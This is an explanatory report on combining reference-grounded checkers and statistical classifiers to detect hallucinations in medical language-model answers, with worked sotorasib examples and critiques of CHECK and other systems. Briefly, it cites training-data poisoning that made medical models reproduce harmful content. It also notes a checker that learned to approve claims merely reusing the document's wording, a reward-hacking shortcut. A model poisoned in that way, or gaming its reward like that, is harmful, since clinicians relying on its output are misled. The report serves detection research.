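# Combining a reference-grounded checker with a statistical classifier to detect hallucinations

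## Background: two ways to find a false statement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. The text can be false and still read smoothly, which researchers call a hallucination. In medicine, a reader who cannot check a false statement may act on it. Software can search for hallucinations by comparing the model's text with a trusted source, or by looking for statistical signs of uncertainty in models' predictions. The two methods fail on different statements, so some systems use both. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes the most explicit published design of this kind, a medical system called CHECK from Moffitt Cancer Center and the University of California San Francisco.

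### One wrong letter

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on tumours with the G12C mutation of the KRAS gene. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report that a language model asked for the drug's target, with identical instructions each time, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, a different mutation.

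Suppose a doctor asks about sotorasib and the model replies that patients take it by mouth once a day, that it targets KRAS G12D, and that the US regulator first approved it in 2021. The reply contains three claims, where a claim is a single statement that can be true or false. The second claim is false and the other two are true. A single verdict on the whole reply would either reject the true claims or accept the false one, so it helps to judge each claim separately.

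A reference-grounded checker (the checker) compares a claim with a reference, which is a trusted text or database. It might retrieve a passage from ONS Voice, a publication of the Oncology Nursing Society, which describes how sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C by forming a bond that locks the protein in an inactive state. A language model acting as judge then reads the claim beside the passage and decides whether the passage supports or contradicts it. Here it should find a contradiction, but this takes a small inference. The passage does not rule out that the drug also acts on G12D, so the judge has to read "its target" as a single mutation. If the search had found only a passage about dosage, the reference would neither support nor contradict the claim, an outcome called a coverage gap.

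A statistical classifier works without a reference. Farquhar and colleagues ask the model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread among them. If six answers give G12C and four give G12D, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. CHECK's classifier instead runs the finished answer through five language models and records the probabilities each one assigns at every token, so the "D" in "G12D" stands out if the models gave "C" a higher probability.

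Both detectors may well flag the claim (judge it false) rather than accept it, but they do so for unrelated reasons, and small changes to the story would make them disagree. If the doctor had happened to receive the correct answer, G12C, repeated sampling would still have given an entropy of 0.97 bits, because the entropy depends on the question and not on which answer the doctor received. The classifier would then flag a true claim. If the model had instead learned G12D firmly from bad training data, it would answer G12D all ten times, the entropy would be zero, and the classifier would accept a false claim. The checker would judge the claim correctly in both cases, provided that its reference covers the drug and is correct.

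### False is not the same as unsupported

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for two different faults. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". A claim is factual when it is true in the world, and faithful when the reference (or whatever text the system retrieved) entails it. Most claims that have one property have the other, which is why checkers work, but a true claim may not be entailed by the reference, and the reference may entail a false one.

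Sotorasib's approval history shows how faithfulness to a reference can differ from truth. In a notice of May 28, 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2021) approved the drug for adults with previously treated KRAS G12C-mutated lung cancer, and the original label lists that indication. If that label is the reference and its indications section is read as a full list of approved uses, the claim "sotorasib is approved only for lung cancer" is faithful. But the claim is false today, because on January 16, 2025 the FDA (2025) approved the drug, together with panitumumab, for certain colorectal cancers with the same mutation. The claim "sotorasib with panitumumab is an approved treatment for colorectal cancer" is true, but the 2021 label does not support it, and a strict judge that treats the label as exhaustive would mark it as contradicted.

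Many evaluations count a true statement as an error if the reference text doesn't support it. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. They class the addition as an "extrinsic" hallucination because the source text doesn't mention the date, although they note that it may be accurate. If the date is accurate, the addition is unfaithful to the source but isn't a hallucination under the narrower definition, which requires a hallucination to be false. A checker measures faithfulness directly, but it measures factuality only to the extent that its reference is complete, current and correct.

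### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can go wrong by accepting a false claim or by flagging a true one, and a single accuracy figure hides the balance between them. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested CHECK's classifier on 454 answers to questions about clinical trials that they had held back from its training. The rates that they publish fix the underlying counts by arithmetic:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
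|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False answers | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| True answers | 14 | 358 | 372 |
| Total | 68 | 386 | 454 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of false claims that the detector flags, 54 of 82, or 66%. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags, 14 of 372, or about 4%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, 54 of 68, or 79%. Overall accuracy is 91%, but a program that accepted every claim would score 82% because most of the claims are true.

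In the table, "true" and "false" are the verdicts of CHECK's own checker, and the test set leaves out every answer on which the checker reached no clear verdict. The table therefore shows how well the classifier reproduces the checker's clear verdicts, but not how often the two are both wrong about the same answer.

Precision depends heavily on how common falsehoods are. When the language model Llama 3.3 70B answered the trial questions from curated summaries, CHECK's checker marked only 0.3% of its answers as hallucinations. Suppose that 0.3% of 10,000 such answers are false, and that the classifier keeps the sensitivity and false-alarm rate in the table. It would catch about 20 of the 30 false answers and raise about 375 false alarms. Only about one flag in twenty would be correct, so people paid to review the flags would mostly be checking true answers.

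Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random false claim as riskier than a random true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CHECK's classifier reached 0.95 on the trial answers and 0.96 on a second test of 140 passages about medical disorders, for which GPT-4o had written both the accurate and the falsified versions. The classifier ranked claims about equally well on both tests, but its rates of detection and false alarms differed widely. On the trial answers, it caught 66% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the true ones. On the second test, those rates were 97% and 21%.

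Another property of a detector is calibration, or how well its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, 30% of the claims it scores as 30% likely to be false are false. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the claims are ranked, and halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues describe CHECK as properly calibrated, and they show that GPT-4o's accuracy on medical exam questions falls from above 96% among the answers with the lowest hallucination scores to between 70% and 87% among the two-fifths with the highest. This is good evidence that the scores rank answers usefully, but because the answers are binned by rank, it does not show whether a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% chance of error. The difference matters in practice when a system weighs a classifier's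 score against the consequences of a mistake.

### Why the two methods grew up apart

The two detectors target the same errors, but Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* that research on them developed in two fields, with separate test sets, measures and publication venues.

Fact verification came out of information retrieval and the study of fake news. It treats a text as a standalone object, so it checks a rumour, a newspaper sentence and a chatbot's reply in the same way, by looking for evidence and judging whether the evidence agrees. In the notation of Su and colleagues, the estimated probability that a claim *y* is false depends only on the claim and a body of evidence *E*. Hallucination detection arrived with large language models and studies the model that produced the text. Its estimate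 can also use the prompt *x* and signals *F* from the generating model *M*, such as token probabilities, internal activations, or agreement among repeated answers. The estimate can include evidence *E* as well, but most methods in this field omit it, since their main attraction is that they don't need retrieval.

These different inputs made the benchmarks incompatible. FEVER, a standard test set for fact verification, consists of labeled claims, which are what a checker needs. A method that samples a model's answer ten times cannot use FEVER, because the claims are not a model's answers to questions. Researchers have instead collected and labeled outputs from particular language models. Su and colleagues object that such a collection becomes outdated along with the model that produced it and cannot test a detector on newer models.

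Su and colleagues call the barrier impassable, which seems too strong. CHECK's classifier can score text that none of its own models wrote, and Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues used it with three Llama models on GPT-4o's answers. It could in principle score a FEVER claim the same way, though the score would reflect how improbable the sentence is under other models rather than how uncertain its author was. The barrier remains for methods that depend on the author's internal states or repeated answers.

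The paper's remedy is UniFact, a framework that stores questions instead of answers. It puts a question to the language model being tested, records the reply and the model's internal signals, and has a separate judge model label the reply by comparing it with a known correct answer and supporting documents. The checkers then receive the text and must find their own evidence in Wikipedia, while the classifiers receive the signals. Four undergraduates reviewed the labels of 1,602 replies and agreed with 97% of the judge's "hallucination" labels and 99% of the others. This framework allowed both families to be tested on the same replies. Neither was consistently better, and some combinations did better than either alone.

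### Three causes of a false answer

The two methods might complement each other because a model can be wrong for different reasons. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues distinguish three. In confusion, the model lacks the answer and responds anyway, with tokens to which it assigns low probability. In confabulation, it assigns high probability to a plausible but false statement. In contamination, it has learned a falsehood from its training data.

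They expect the classifier to catch confusion, because an uncertain model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, which raises the entropy. Confabulation is harder to catch because the model's predictions look confident even though they are wrong. To detect it, the classifier compares several models. If one assigns the statement a high probability and the others do not, the distance between their probability distributions indicates an error. They think contamination needs the checker or a human expert, because a falsehood that many models learned from the same web pages produces the same stable, confident predictions as a fact. They cite work in which corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training tokens made medical models reproduce harmful content.

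This division of labour is a hypothesis with some indirect support. CHECK's training labels separate facts from hallucinations but do not record causes, so CHECK does not report how many confabulations the classifier caught. The support comes from an analysis of which statistical features mattered most, in which entropy and disagreement between models both ranked high. The distinction between confabulation and contamination also depends on which models are compared. Three of CHECK's five belong to the Llama 3 family, and an error that all five share will look like a fact to the classifier, whatever its origin. Contamination can also get past the checker if the reference contains the same mistake.

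Papers in this literature use the same terms to mean different things. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of its training data. Their sotorasib example is a confabulation in this sense, but in CHECK's terms it looks more like confusion. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps the older usage, applying the word to mutually inconsistent answers from a model that lacks the knowledge. From here on, this report uses the three words as CHECK defines them.

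### The path of a claim

In a combined system, the claim goes to both detectors. The checker returns a verdict, which in CHECK is that the reference supports the claim, contradicts it, does neither, or does both. The classifier returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag or an acceptance. An arbitration rule then uses both results to decide whether to accept the claim, reject it, or escalate it to a human reviewer. CHECK's rule accepts or rejects the claim when the detectors agree and escalates it when they disagree. It also escalates coverage gaps, with the classifier's verdict as a provisional answer.

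In the sotorasib example, if the model sometimes outputs G12C and sometimes G12D, the reference contradicts "G12D", the classifier flags it, and the system rejects it. If the model and the comparison models have all firmly learned G12D, the classifier accepts the claim, the checker flags it, and a reviewer decides. The true claim about colorectal cancer also goes to a reviewer, because the 2021 label used as the reference doesn't include that use. The outdated label does support the false claim that sotorasib is approved only for lung cancer, and models trained mostly on text written before 2025 may assign that claim a high probability. If so, both detectors accept it, which is a joint miss, and the rule doesn't send it to a reviewer because the detectors agree.

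## The reference-grounded checker

A checker works in four steps. It splits an answer into claims, finds the reference passage relevant to each claim, tests whether the passage entails the claim, and returns a verdict. Most of the accuracy figures below cover only the third step, because the benchmarks supply both the claim and the passage. In a working system, errors from the first two steps add to those from the third.

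### Splitting the answer and finding the passage

CHECK can evaluate a paragraph, a sentence or a single claim. Its main results are for whole answers, where one false detail can change the verdict to "hallucination", and the verdict doesn't show which detail was false. To get single claims, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues split the answers into sentences and had GPT-4 break each sentence into its smallest units of meaning. They had tried Llama 3.3 70B first, but its claims were wordier and sometimes duplicated each other.

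In CHECK's data, hallucinations made up about 32% of the labelled claims but only 20% of the labelled answers. The rate should be lower for claims, because a single false claim makes a whole answer false even if the answer's other claims are true. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The judge may have missed wrong details when it assessed whole answers, or splitting the answers into claims may have turned some true statements into false ones.

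Splitting an answer into claims can remove context that the checker needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a sentence about remarks that John Smith made on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim leaves out the podcast, a checker may find evidence that he opposes government regulation of AI or healthcare and conclude that the claim is false, although this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. *TriQua* (2026) treats this loss of context as a primary difficulty of the approach. Splitting can also produce redundant claims, which *MedScore* (2025) describes in medical answers, so that the same fact counts twice in the answer's score. Splitting too little can also cause errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the checker tended to accept compound claims when the evidence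 supported only a part of them.

One manual check suggests that these faults are fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), a system for veterinary answers, had mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 randomly chosen passages. When the researchers corrected the faulty splits by hand and ran the checker again, the scores of the affected passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. That is probably too small to matter when scores are averaged over many answers, but a system that acts on each claim separately still gives the wrong verdict on the claims it split badly.

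In CHECK's main experiment, each question concerned a known clinical trial with its own record, so the passage was easy to find. A doctor's free-form question doesn't come with a record, so the system must search, and every later step depends on what the search returns.

### Trained models and language-model judges

For the entailment test, developers can train a small model on examples of supported and unsupported claims, or prompt a general language model to judge whether the source supports a claim. In 2026 several companies also released decision models, which choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text.

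The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it, so the benchmark measures faithfulness to the document, not truth. The score is balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) defines balanced accuracy as the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

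MiniCheck-7B, a trained checker with seven billion parameters, scores 77.4. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reaches 78.1 with a one-billion-parameter model trained to reason before it answers. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) give the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, where the top five systems, all decision models, score between 78.5 and 79.5. They also tested a frontier language model as sole judge on 2,992 sampled claims, and it scored 79.6. Their 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, every leading system scores about 60.

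The kinds of error differ far more than the averages. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, on 2,675 responses from the RAGTruth dataset. The table shows two of its results beside two from Hobbs and Hinson, who don't name their models.

| Checker | Test | Supported text accepted | Unsupported text flagged | Balanced accuracy |
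|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | RAGTruth | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol (language model) | RAGTruth | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7 |
| Reader A (decision model) | LLM-AggreFact sample | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Reader C (language model) | LLM-AggreFact sample | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 responses are unsupported. At the RAGTruth rates, Decider would flag 973 responses, of which 685 would be unsupported. GPT-6 Sol would flag 3,533, of which 941 would be unsupported. GPT-6 Sol would therefore catch 256 more unsupported responses than Decider but raise about 2,300 more false alarms, a tradeoff that balanced accuracy does not show. The whole test cost about 9 cents with Decider and 11 dollars with GPT-6 Sol.

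Trained checkers can also fail badly outside their training data. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0, no better than chance, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7. For a medical system, this weakness matters more than a one-point difference on the general benchmark.

Hobbs and Hinson's system, which their company sells, runs each part of a claim through two decision models, and also uses a language model unless both confidently find the claim supported. It counts a contradiction only when two models agree. Its overall score of 79.5 matches that of the best single checker, but it did better on long news articles with summaries of several sentences. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries of these articles, while Reader A alone caught 21, often because checking the summary one sentence at a time isolated a single wrong detail. The margin is uncertain because there were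 only 57 such cases.

### CHECK's double question

CHECK's judge tests whether it can deduce a claim from explicit statements in the reference, and whether it can deduce the claim's negation. Testing only for support would not distinguish a false claim from one that the reference doesn't cover. The two results give four possible verdicts, each with a score.

One of Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues' published trial summaries can illustrate all four. It describes a drug trial in children with low-grade astrocytoma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The design section lists 11 enrolled patients, while the results section reports tumour responses "out of 9 participants". The two numbers are compatible if doctors could not assess two of the children, but the judge has to infer that. Suppose a model's answer includes the claim "eleven patients enrolled in the trial".

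| Claim supported? | Negation supported? | Verdict | Score | How the claim could receive it |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Yes | No | Fact | 1 | The judge reads the design section and treats the nine as a subset |
| No | Yes | Hallucination | 0 | The judge sees only the results section and infers that nine enrolled |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error | 0.5 | The judge reads both sections and takes nine as a rival total |
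| No | No | Coverage gap | 0.5 | The judge sees only the eligibility criteria |

The claim and the trial are the same in every row, and only the passage and the judge's reading of it change. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues define a judgment error as a sign that the database may contradict itself. In the third row, however, the judge is at fault, and in their results they also describe these cases as judge inconsistency. Conflicting evidence and no evidence both score 0.5, so a system that has to handle them differently needs the verdict as well as the score.

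### From 31% to 0.3%

The reference in CHECK's main experiment is a curated database of clinical trials. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues downloaded 519,600 trial records from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov in November 2024 and kept the 68,152 with reported results. The raw records are long, deeply nested files, so they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite them section by section as structured summaries. Human evaluators scored a sample of the summaries for completeness and accuracy against the registry.

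The researchers then drew 100 trials at random and put 15 questions about each to Llama 3.3 70B, covering topics such as eligibility, primary outcome and serious adverse events. They asked every question three times, once with only the trial's title, once with the raw record and once with the curated summary, which gave 1,500 answers per context. Llama 3.3 70B also judged the answers.

| Context given to the model | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
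|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Raw record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The fall from 31% to 0.3% came from changing the text that the model could read before it answered, though the paper's abstract presents it as CHECK's achievement. The checker only counted the errors, and the classifier, the arbitration rule and human reviewers had no part in the fall. Most of it, from 31% to 3.6%, came with the raw record, which anyone can download. That is a good argument for giving a model the relevant document, but it isn't evidence that running two detectors removes hallucinations.

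The last step, from 3.6% to 0.3%, is harder to interpret because the curated summary was both the model's source and the checker's reference. If the summary omitted or garbled a result, an answer that repeated the summary would still count as fact, so the 97% measures only faithfulness to the summary.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues call the judge independent, which here can only mean a separate call to the same model. A model that misreads a statistical term while answering may well misread it again while judging, and then the checker accepts the error. For this reason, Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, advises developers to use different models for writing and judging. Three scientists compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with their own, but the paper gives no rate of agreement, so readers cannot tell how many of the "facts" a human expert would have accepted.

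### How a checker goes wrong

If the search misses the relevant passage, the result is at best a coverage gap. Finding only part of the passage can also make a true claim look false, as the example of the nine participants shows. LLM-AggreFact cannot measure these search failures because it supplies the text to check against, and Hobbs and Hinson switched off their system's web search to run it.

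CHECK's November 2024 download will go out of date, as the 2021 sotorasib label did, unless someone refreshes it. A reference can also be wrong from the start, particularly if a language model wrote it. For example, CHECK's software adds a conclusion to the astrocytoma summary saying that the trial "can be considered successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the therapy. The trial had eleven patients and no comparison group, so it could hardly demonstrate either. If the reference given to the judge includes this conclusion, the judge will mark the same overstatement in an answer as a fact.

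Many judges are too literal and reject fair paraphrases. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, the model that CHECK uses as judge, marked claims false whenever they involved rounding, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow it. The astrocytoma summary gives a two-year survival rate of 63.6%, and a judge this literal would reject an answer of 64%. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, while Reader A alone accepted 88%. AI agents examined a sample of 30 errors and found that the system's mistakes on WiCE came mostly from rejecting fair paraphrases or being too strict about trivial details. No human checked the agents' analysis.

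The reverse mistake is to accept a false claim because it shares words with the passage. ThinknCheck reports this problem with a training method that rewarded correct verdicts without teaching the reasoning. The model drifted towards approving any claim that reused the document's phrasing. Such a checker would probably accept "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", which differs from the truth by one letter.

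**True statements that the reference omits.** Coverage gaps made up 16% of Llama's answers from raw records and 2% of its answers from summaries. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think that many of the gaps from raw records were true answers, since the registry record contains details that the summary omits and the judge therefore lacked. People who reviewed a few gaps also found true answers that the judge had failed to match with differently worded statements in the database. A scheme that counts every unsupported claim as an error penalises the model both when the reference lacks the information and when the judge misses a match. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that an answer may contain examples and hypotheticals, which no reference could confirm, and that treating them as claims can unfairly lower its score.

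### Grades of support

CHECK gives a claim the same score of 1 whether it rests on a number from the registry or on a conclusion that a language model added. GSAR grades the support instead. Kamelhar, an engineer at Oracle, designed it for reports in which software agents investigate computer failures. A judge model sorts the report's claims into four groups: grounded (*G*), ungrounded (*U*), contradicted (*X*) and complementary (*K*), where a complementary claim offers an alternative view that conflicts with nothing else. Each claim also has a weight for its type of evidence. A direct match with a tool's output has weight 1.0, specific data 0.95, and an inference by the model 0.60. With each letter standing for the total weight of its group, the report's score is

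*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

where *ρ* is a penalty between 0 and 1, set to 0.5 by default. A report that scores at least 0.80 goes out. Between 0.65 and 0.80 the system rewrites the text, and below 0.65 it collects new evidence.

Kamelhar works through a report with five claims. Two are grounded: that a processor reached 97% load (1.0) and that requests dropped at the same time (0.95). A guess that a runaway background job was responsible is ungrounded (0.60), and a mention of a regional network fault as another possibility is complementary (0.85). A log contradicts the fifth claim, that the overload was brief (0.60). The score is 2.80 / 3.70, or 0.757, so the system rewrites the report without running its tools again.

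Under this penalty, proof that a claim is false can leave a report with a higher score than a lack of evidence would. If no log had existed, the claim about the brief overload would have been merely ungrounded. It would have added 0.60 to the denominator instead of 0.30, and the score would have been 0.70. Since *ρ* cannot exceed 1, a contradiction never lowers the score more than a lack of evidence does, which seems backwards for medicine. CHECK's order is more natural, with a score of 0 for a contradiction and 0.5 for a lack of evidence.

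GSAR's score also depends heavily on the judge. Kamelhar had a model write 200 summaries with deliberate overstatements for each of four judge models. With GPT-5.4 as judge, 135 of the 200 passed, but with Claude Opus 4.7 only 24 did. He had no human graders, so he compared the scores of 50 summaries judged by GPT-5.4 with grades from Opus. The correlation was −0.24 (95% interval −0.49 to +0.02), compared with +0.53 on single claims. This was partly because GPT-5.4 often treated remarks such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, with a weight of 0.70, so summaries with many such remarks could score high even if they also contained invented claims.

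## The statistical classifier

A classifier can score a claim even when the checker finds no relevant passage. But it uses no direct evidence about the world, so it works only to the extent that language models are less certain or less consistent when they are wrong.

### Token probabilities

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "sotorasib targets KRAS G12" a model gives the correct token, "C", a probability of 0.6 and a false one, "D", a probability of 0.4. In the false answer, many of the tokens around "D", such as the last part of the drug's name, have probabilities close to 1.

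A common way to score a whole answer is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of its tokens. Averaging can hide a single doubtful token. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a perplexity of 1.01. If the probability of one token drops to 0.4, the perplexity rises only to 1.03.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

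*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

In the example, the entropy is 0.97 bits whichever letter the text contains. Entropy shows that the model was uncertain at that position, and the token's probability shows whether the text contains the less likely option. Both signals mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, entropy is high where the model is equally likely to write "drug" or "medicine", although the choice doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

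### Disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording because it compares the meanings of whole answers. If *cⱼ* of the *N* sampled answers fall into group *j*, the formula is:

*SE* = −Σ (*cⱼ*/*N*) log₂(*cⱼ*/*N*)

In the earlier example of six answers for G12C and four for G12D, the first group contributes 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.442 bits and the second contributes 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.529 bits, for a total of 0.97 bits. A split of nine to one gives 0.47 bits.

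Ten samples can easily miss a less common answer. If a model answers G12D one time in ten and G12C otherwise, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples will be G12C and the entropy will be zero. Taking more samples requires a lot of compute, because the system has to generate each answer and compare its meaning with that of other answers, and ten answers already form 45 pairs.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the number of samples needed. The method starts with a prior belief about how the model's answers are distributed over meanings, then updates it after each sample using the probability of the sampled answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.95, other meanings can have at most 0.05 between them, but if it has a probability of 0.3, they could have up to 0.7. Even one sample is therefore informative, whereas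 an estimate based only on counting groups is always zero after one sample. The method keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. It detected hallucinations as well as the original method with 59% of the samples.

### Comparing models and reading their internal states

A model's own entropy doesn't reveal a confabulation, but a comparison with another model may. The usual measure of the difference between two models' predictions *P* and *Q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

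*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log [*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)]

Suppose one model gives "D" a probability of 0.9 and "C" 0.1, and another model gives the reverse. Each has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, but the divergence between them is 2.5 bits. If both had learned G12D equally firmly, the divergence would be zero. A high divergence shows that the models disagree but not which one is right, and at this position it would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

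A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every token, instead of its output. Researchers collect the hidden states for answers they have labelled true or false and train the probe to predict the label. Another kind of probe learns to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling. Both kinds need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models. CHECK doesn't use hidden states.

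### How CHECK's classifier works

CHECK combines token probabilities with divergence between models. At each position in the finished answer, its five scoring models assign a probability to every possible next token. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues call this forced inference.

For each token, the software records the entropy, the rank of the actual token among the candidates, and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens. It also computes the KL divergence between each pair of models. This produces a table with one row per token, so longer answers have more rows. To give every answer the same number of features, the software summarises each column by five statistical moments: the mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis and hyperskewness. Skewness and hyperskewness measure how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are. These higher moments are useful because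 a single improbable letter hardly changes the mean but makes the values very lopsided.

Three learning algorithms each use these features to estimate whether the answer is false: a random forest, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees. A second logistic regression combines the three estimates, a method called stacking.

The classifier uses many features for the size of its training set. If it keeps every feature for all five models and ten pairs of models, each answer has about 1,350 features. The published test set of 454 answers was a fifth of the data, so the training set had about 1,800 answers. When the number of features is this close to the number of training answers, a flexible classifier can easily learn accidental patterns.

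### What the training set could teach by accident

The training labels came from CHECK's checker. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues kept the answers the checker marked as fact or hallucination and left out coverage gaps and judgment errors. They used answers Llama 3.3 70B had written from the curated summaries or the trial titles alone, but not those written from raw records.

As a result, the true and false examples came mostly from different contexts. At the rates the paper reports for 1,500 answers per context, about 1,455 of the 2,025 true examples came from summaries, and about 465 of the 470 false ones came from titles. The size of the test set implies about 2,270 answers instead of 2,495, so some must be missing, but the imbalance is too large for the missing answers to matter much.

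The classifier could therefore score well by recognising the context. A rule that flagged every answer written from a title and accepted every answer written from a summary would catch 99% of the false examples and flag 28% of the true ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.85, although it would use no information about whether an answer was true. CHECK's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 and wrongly flagged only 4% of the true answers, so it has probably learned more than the context. But the paper compares its result with 0.5, when the relevant baseline for this test is 0.85.

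The context an answer was written from could affect the features. Answers written from a summary tend to repeat its figures and phrases, while answers written from a title have to be vague or invented. The copied tokens would be easy to predict if the scoring models were given the summary. Without it, a figure such as a survival rate of 63.6% would be hard to predict even when it was true. The paper doesn't state which arrangement it used, but either could create differences unrelated to truth. A fairer test would use only the thousand or so labelled answers written from titles, where the true and false examples share a context, but the paper doesn't report one.

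Another weakness is that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues split the training and test data randomly by answer instead of by trial, so answers about the same trial can appear in both sets. Leaving out the coverage gaps also removes about 435 title-only answers that the reference couldn't settle. The AUROC of 0.95 therefore doesn't cover such cases, where a combined system depends most on its classifier.

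### Falsehoods written to order

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the method on other kinds of text.

| Test | Origin of the false examples | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Answers about clinical trials | Llama 3.3 70B's own errors, nearly all from titles | AUROC 0.95 |
| Single claims from the trial answers | The same errors | AUROC 0.90 |
| Passages about disorders | GPT-4o falsified accurate passages | AUROC 0.96 |
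| Single claims from the disorder passages | The same falsifications | AUROC 0.76 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | Wrong options in a multiple-choice exam | AUROC 0.95 |
| HealthBench, health conversations | GPT-4o falsified its own answers | 98.4% accuracy |

The disorder passages partly answer the objection about context, since GPT-4o wrote the accurate and false versions in the same style. But the errors are unusually easy to detect, because GPT-4o was instructed to include "clear factual errors that a medical professional would recognize". Other models are more likely to give a low probability to these deliberate errors than to natural hallucinations, which were probable enough for a model to write when asked for the truth.

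The classifier is less accurate when it judges single claims than whole passages. A falsified passage may contain several errors, any of which can raise its score, but a claim may contain only one wrong word and has few tokens for calculating the moments. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that using language models to extract and label the claims introduced mistakes, and that specialist medical models could improve the scores. The claim-level scores, 0.90 and 0.76, are more relevant to a system that accepts or rejects individual claims.

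MedQA also differs from checking a free-form answer because each question has four options, and the classifier scores each one. Choosing the option with the best score gave the correct answer to 79% of the questions, compared with 71% for the average predictions of the scoring models. The features therefore help to choose among given answers, but a doctor reading a chatbot's reply has no list of alternatives.

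For HealthBench, GPT-4o answered health questions and then rewrote each answer as a hallucination while keeping its structure and style. The original answers were labeled as facts, so a detector could succeed just by telling rewritten text from original text. The classifier reached 98.4% accuracy with features from three Llama models. A far simpler method reached 96.2%. The researchers asked GPT-4o five times whether the text contained a hallucination, rewording the question each time, and took the majority answer.

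A later preprint on CHECK, *Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations*, reports AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98 on a wider range of tasks, including summaries of radiology reports, and on newer models such as GPT-5. How much these results add depends on whether the false examples were natural errors or, as in HealthBench, deliberately written falsehoods.

### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

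Results are much weaker on errors that models make unprompted. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen detection methods for the bank BNY, using seven datasets and four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B), which gave 26 usable dataset-model combinations. They usually sampled ten answers per question, and GPT-4.1 labelled the hallucinations, in most cases by comparing an answer with a known correct one. For one dataset, summaries of invented financial reports, a statement counted as a hallucination if the source text didn't support it.

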